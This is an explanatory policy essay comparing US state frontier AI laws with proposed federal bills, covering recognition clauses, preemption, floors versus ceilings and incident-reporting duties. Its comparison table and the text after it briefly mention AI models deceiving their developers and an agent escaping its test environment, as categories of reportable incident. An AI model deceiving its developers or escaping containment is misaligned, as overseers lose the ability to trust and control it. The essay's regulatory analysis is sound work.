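Suppose a broker has two customers who could each lose $10 million in a day. If they have bet in opposite directions, the American rule collects $20 million and the European rule collects nothing. If they have bet the same way, the American rule still collects $20 million. The European rule collects about $28 million, because possible losses grow roughly with the square root of the number of days:

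$20 million × √2 ≈ $28 million

Neither rule was always stricter. The EU and the US reached a settlement in early 2016, after about three years. The Commission recognised the American rules on condition that clearing houses seeking access collected two days' margin on their members' own trades. The EU also changed its rules to accept one day's margin where a clearing house collects it customer by customer. European banks kept their access, and some margin requirements rose, so recognition did not simply adopt the lower standard.

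AI regulators will face the same difficulty with incident reports. A 72-hour deadline for a narrow class of incidents may protect people less than a 15-day deadline for a broad one, and a state office would have to work through actual cases to find out.

### How recognition drifts toward the weaker regime

Recognition can lower protection without anyone deciding to lower it. One cause is that companies can choose whom to deal with, so strict assessors lose customers to lenient ones. In the EU, a certificate from any notified body lets a medical device onto the whole market. In 2012, journalists from the BMJ and the *Daily Telegraph* posed as the makers of a hip implant with faults like those of recalled devices, and found an assessor willing to approve it. The EU responded to this and other scandals by tightening its control of notified bodies, which contributed to the later shortage of them.

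Authorities that recognise another regime can also stop checking for themselves. Foreign regulators approved the Boeing 737 MAX largely on the strength of American work, so their approvals had the same gap. California's clause carries a similar risk because a developer that relies on a federal rule no longer has to send its incident reports to California. State officials then lose their best way of noticing if federal officials fail to act on those reports. The duty to revoke a designation also depends on what the federal rule requires, so it might not apply if the rule stays the same but the agency stops enforcing it. California could reduce this risk by asking for a copy of each federal report, which would be almost no extra work for the developer.

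Legislators may also soften a law to match a neighbour's. *Why SB 53 Would Be Inadequate As A Federal Standard* (2025), a paper from the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation, praised the bill passed by New York's legislature for barring companies from releasing models that posed unreasonable catastrophic risks. The rewritten act closely follows California's and has no such duty. Pressure for uniformity and industry opposition led New York to drop it, with no federal law involved.

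### Mappings between technical standards

A mapping, or crosswalk, is a softer form of recognition. It matches each requirement in one document to the closest one in another, so a company can see which existing work it can reuse. NIST has published crosswalks between its AI Risk Management Framework and other documents, including Singapore's AI Verify testing framework.

Good mappings record how closely two requirements match. NIST's general method, published in 2024, allows for two requirements to be equal, to partly overlap, or for one to contain the other. For example, one standard might require a company to log every incident, and another might require it to log every incident and find the cause. A company that follows the first has done part of the work for the second, and the mapping shows what remains.

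A mapping does not bind regulators. It saves a company staff time comparing documents, but an authority can still ask for its own form. A mapping can also match terms that mean different things. ISO/IEC 42001 lets an organisation set its own objectives for managing AI, while the EU AI Act focuses on harm to the people a product affects. A "risk assessment" under the ISO standard could therefore concentrate on the company's reputation, and a careless mapping could still match it to the Act's requirement. Partly for this reason, European standards bodies wrote a separate quality management standard for the Act.

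Mappings reduce protection less than legal recognition can, because every law still applies in full. They are most useful to a company that already follows one standard and wants to know what a second would add.

### Federal floors and ceilings

A federal floor sets a minimum and lets states go further. Many states, for example, require higher pay than the federal minimum wage. A ceiling stops states from adding to the federal rule, as federal law does for nutrition labels on most packaged food. If Congress set a 15-day deadline for incident reports, New York could keep its 72-hour deadline under a floor but not under a ceiling.

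Congress can write preemption into a statute, and courts can also infer it where nobody can obey both state and federal law or where federal law leaves no room for state rules. Morrison Foerster thinks the equivalence clauses reduce the chance that a court would infer preemption. A developer that can satisfy state law by obeying federal law will struggle to show that the two conflict.

How much a ceiling removes depends on its wording. Many proposals exempt "generally applicable" laws, but LawAI's *AI Preemption and "Generally Applicable" Laws* finds that experts agree on very little about what the phrase means, except that such a law does not single out AI. On that reading, ordinary negligence law should survive because it covers faulty ladders as well as chatbots, but a law written for chatbots might be preempted.

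### The campaign for one federal standard

The first serious attempt at preemption, a provision of the 2025 budget bill, would have stopped states from enforcing most laws that restrict AI without offering federal safety rules in exchange. In its original form, the ban would have lasted ten years. The Senate removed the provision on 1 July by 99 votes to 1. In *State Autonomy in AI Governance*, Hung (2026) calls the vote a clear rejection but sees lasting pressure to centralise authority. In November President Trump demanded "one Federal Standard", and in early December Republicans tried and failed to put preemption in a defence bill, according to Bloomberg Government's *Trump Signs Order Seeking to Limit State-Level AI Regulation*.

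Trump then signed Executive Order 14365 on 11 December 2025. An executive order cannot by itself displace state law, so this order directed federal agencies to press the states. It told the Justice Department to set up an AI Litigation Task Force to sue over state laws, for instance for unconstitutionally regulating interstate commerce. The Commerce Department had 90 days to publish a list of "onerous" state laws and to attach conditions to broadband funding, as Bloomberg Law's *Trump Signs Order Seeking to Limit State-Level AI Regulation* (2025) reports. Alexandra Givens of the Center for Democracy & Technology, a digital-rights group, said the White House had designed the order to deter states from acting.

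The order has had little direct effect. According to the Washington Legal Foundation (2026), a pro-business legal group, only the Justice Department met the 11 March deadline, having created its task force on 9 January. White & Case's *State AI laws under federal scrutiny* advised companies to keep complying with state laws in the meantime.

On 20 March 2026 the White House published a legislative framework that asked Congress to preempt state laws that "unduly burden" AI development, according to the compliance site Tech Jacks Solutions. The framework offered little on safety in return. A passage on frontier models, quoted in the commentary *The Federal AI Policy Framework*, asked Congress to ensure that security agencies have the technical capacity to understand these models, but left developers' duties unchanged.

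The political mood shifted in April, when Anthropic announced Mythos and its hacking abilities. Since then, federal proposals have usually paired preemption with duties for developers.

### From the June draft to the December bills

On 4 June 2026 Representatives Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, released a 269-page draft called the Great American AI Act. It would have barred states for three years from "specifically regulating the development" of AI models. Trahan's office said in a document that the draft would "federalize" the frontier AI laws of California, New York and Illinois, according to Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026). The draft itself did not distinguish between federalising a law and preempting it. It would also have displaced AB 2013, a California law that requires developers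 to publish summaries of their training data.

Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal* (2026) points out that the line between developing and deploying a model is hard to draw. If a state banned chatbots that encourage self-harm, a company might comply by filtering answers, which is deployment, or by retraining the model, which is development. If only retraining worked, the company could argue that the draft displaced the ban.

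Safety advocates supported the draft's duties but objected to its preemption. In *Congress Should Do Something*, Bullock (2026) judged it the best federal framework for frontier AI yet proposed, but harmful on balance as written because its preemption was so broad.

The sponsors narrowed the clause during seven weeks of consultation, according to a press release on Capitol Releases, and introduced the FRONTIER Act on 23 July. The *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) from Rep. Lori Trahan's office says this version barred states from imposing new substantive obligations on AI developers concerning transparency about catastrophic risk, outside auditing and verification, or incident reporting. It spared laws on how people use AI, laws that protect minors and laws that apply generally. The summary says the clause was aimed at the three state frontier laws, although the word "new" might suggest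 that existing laws would survive.

By early December Trahan had revised the FRONTIER Act again, and two stronger proposals had appeared. Hashim and colleagues find that all three would create a regulator in the Commerce Department and let the government block dangerous models, and that none would preempt stronger state laws.

| Proposal | Main new duty | Who checks | Stronger state laws |
|---|---|---|---|
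| Great American AI Act, June draft | Framework, reports, regular verification | Licensed private verifiers | Displaced for three years, if they regulate development |
| FRONTIER Act, July version | Framework that meets federal minimums | Private auditors, plus licensed verifiers for the largest developers | Displaced in three areas |
| FRONTIER Act, revised | No binding federal safety standards | Private verifiers | Stand |
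| MONITOR Act | Approval before release | Private verifiers | Stand |
| SAFE AI Act, discussion draft | Meet government safety standards | Government evaluators inside companies | Stand |

Senator Adam Schiff, a California Democrat, sponsors the MONITOR Act. The SAFE AI Act comes from Democrats Sara Jacobs and Don Beyer and Republican Celeste Maloy. Jacobs calls it "a floor – not a ceiling" (Office of Rep. Sara Jacobs, *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation*, 2026), and Maloy stresses that it lets Utah set its own safeguards. Obernolte, who led the July version of the FRONTIER Act, is not formally on the revised version, though Trahan says they are still talking.

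### The case for a single national rule

A developer trains one model and sells it in every state, so a state rule about training works as a national rule. If one state banned a model that the other 49 would accept, the developer would have to change the model for everyone or leave that state. If it changed the model, people elsewhere would be affected by a decision of legislators they cannot vote out. Dean Ball, a policy writer who worked on AI in the Trump White House, argues in a draft statute that a patchwork of state rules on design, training and release burdens interstate commerce and impedes competition, particularly for start-ups and open-source projects. He also argues that it "fragments safety practices", which should interest safety advocates most. A company with one demanding test programme may well be safer than one that runs several mediocre programmes to match different statutes.

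The cost argument depends more on how much the laws differ than on how many there are. Under the earlier assumptions, filing the same quarterly summary with another state takes four hours, or 16 hours a year. If all 50 states copied the present laws, filing in the 49 additional states would take 784 hours and cost about $118,000 a year, or 0.02% of revenue for a company earning $500 million. But if ten states each required their own audit at $2 million, the company would pay $20 million, or 4% of its revenue, which could be a serious burden.

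The claim about start-ups is weaker for frontier laws, which exempt small companies from most duties. Displacing California's training-data law would help start-ups more, since it applies to developers of any size. The July bill's narrower clause would therefore have mainly benefited the richest companies.

The constitutional claim is also uncertain. In 2023 the Supreme Court let California ban the sale of pork from farms that confine pigs too tightly, although most of the cost fell on farmers in other states. A state law that treats local and outside companies alike is hard to strike down under the Commerce Clause, so developers who want a single national rule probably need Congress to pass it.

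### The case for leaving state law in place

States have acted while Congress has not. Brad Carson, ARI's president, told Roll Call that the June draft would turn the current floor "into a federal ceiling" while the technology was changing fast. Under a ceiling, states could not respond to a new danger until Congress or a federal agency did.

The federal record on deadlines supports this worry. Most agencies missed the deadlines in the December 2025 order, and the federal rule on cyber incident reports is more than a year behind schedule. The U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026) gave large developers up to a year after enactment to publish a framework. If state duties had ended when the president signed the bill, companies would have had no American legal duty to follow a framework for up to a year. Legislators could prevent this by starting preemption only when the matching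 federal duty takes effect.

The SAFE AI Act would also take effect slowly. According to Hashim and colleagues, the power to order an emergency halt would start almost immediately, but most other measures would take 18 months. Because the bill leaves state laws in force, California's duties would cover part of the gap.

State laws also gave Congress a model for its own bills. The Future of Privacy Forum finds that the June draft closely tracked the state frontier laws, and the later federal bills include audit requirements similar to Illinois's. A federal ceiling imposed in 2025 would have prevented those state experiments.

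State groups are less convincing when they treat every extra state duty as protection. The ownership statements in New York and Illinois are mostly paperwork, and a federal registry could replace them without making anyone less safe. ARI's *The Path for Federal Frontier AI Governance* accepts narrow preemption in principle, but only if the federal law first meets minimum conditions, including independent assurance that the government supplies until a private market matures.

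### Which duties would remain

Comparing the duties one by one is more informative than either side's slogans. The table compares the state laws with the two federal versions that would have displaced them.

| Duty | State laws | June draft | FRONTIER Act, July version |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safety framework | Developer sets the content within listed topics | Similar | Federal minimum requirements |
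| Loss-of-control incidents | Reportable only if someone is hurt | No injury needed | No injury needed |
| Deception of the developer | Reportable | Left out | Reportable |
| Outside check | Yearly compliance audit in Illinois, from 2028 | Licensed verifier, every six months | Yearly audit; continuing assessment of the largest |
| Ownership filing | New York and Illinois | None | Federal registration |
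| Whistleblowers | Protection and anonymous channel in California and Illinois | Protection, no required channel | Outside the bill, so state rules probably survive |
| Maximum penalty | $1m to $3m per violation | $1m per violation per day | $1m per violation per day; $10m for breaching an emergency order |

The June draft was weaker than state law in important ways. It left out deception, the only category that might have made the 2026 Hugging Face hack reportable in California. It gave developers 15 days to report most incidents, five times as long as New York and Illinois allow. But under the draft, an agent's escape from its test environment would probably have counted as a loss of control even if nobody was hurt.

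The July version was at least as demanding as state law on most of these points. A developer that operated for 30 days without a required framework could have owed up to $30 million. Coverage under the bill depended on spending as well as income. A laboratory that had earned $100 million and spent $3 billion on AI over three years would be exempt from the state framework duty, because its yearly revenue is below $500 million, but the July bill would have covered it. State law would cover a company that earned $600 million a year and had spent only $800 million on AI over three years, but the July bill would not have.

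The July bill also preempted state law outside its clause on the subject, by giving licensed verifiers immunity from federal and state lawsuits over catastrophic harm from models they had assessed. The only exception was for wilful misconduct that caused death or serious injury, so people injured by a model that a careless verifier had passed could not have sued the verifier. Few firms might take the job without some protection, but this much immunity removes one reason to do it well. The regulator could still have revoked a verifier's licence.

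The bill would also have limited federal power by making an emergency order the only way for federal officials to restrict a frontier model because of imminent catastrophic risk. A provisional order could have lasted 45 days, and the developer could have requested a hearing and received a decision within 30 days. The procedure would have been clearer for developers than the export directive that took two models offline in June 2026, though an 18-day outage could still have ended before the hearing did.

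The July bill would still have let state attorneys general sue and opt in to receive reports, although a federal case over the same violations would have put their suits on hold. This would have preserved some of the independence that comes from a second enforcer, but states would have lost the power to write a stronger rule after the next incident.

A federal law that preempted state AI rules would not remove European duties. A developer that sells in Europe would still have to do the testing that the Code of Practice requires, or comply with the AI Act in an equivalent way. Preemption would mainly spare it state filings, fees and any separate state audits.

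### Combining a floor with recognition

A federal floor on its own would add a fourth American regime to the three state laws. The December bills therefore offer more protection but would add paperwork unless the states recognise federal compliance. The next table assumes a federal law with the same duties and deadlines as the strictest state.

| Arrangement | Reports per incident | Quarterly summaries filed per year |
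|---|---|---|
| Three state laws, no federal law | 3 | 12 |
| Federal floor, no recognition | 4 | 16 |
| Federal floor, recognised under the present state clauses | 1 | 16 |
| Federal ceiling | 1 | 4 |

For incident reports, a floor with recognition saves almost as much work as a ceiling. The difference is 12 summary filings a year, or 48 hours per company at four hours each, and the states could remove it by extending their recognition clauses to the summaries. The 48 hours a ceiling would save are small compared with the loss of every stronger rule a state might write later.

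Recognition would spare developers duplicate reports only if the federal rule were strict enough. New York could hardly treat a 15-day deadline as substantially equivalent to its own 72 hours, so developers would have to report to New York separately until Congress shortened the federal deadline. Companies that dislike duplicate filings would therefore have a reason to support a stronger federal rule, whereas a federal ceiling on state rules would give them a reason to support a weak one.

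Congress could also write recognition into the federal law instead of leaving it to state offices' discretion. ARI (2026) proposes this in an August blueprint, under which federal compliance would satisfy any state requirement that is equivalent or less demanding. Developers would gain a right that the state clauses do not give them, and states could still require more. Courts would have to decide which requirements are less demanding, and the clearing-house dispute suggests that some of these decisions would take years. A federal office could shorten the process by publishing a list of matching requirements and updating it whenever a state changed its law.

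Bills that have not passed when the current Congress ends on 3 January 2027 will lapse, and sponsors will have to reintroduce them. Democrats will control the next Congress, according to Hashim and colleagues. New York's act takes effect on 1 January 2027.
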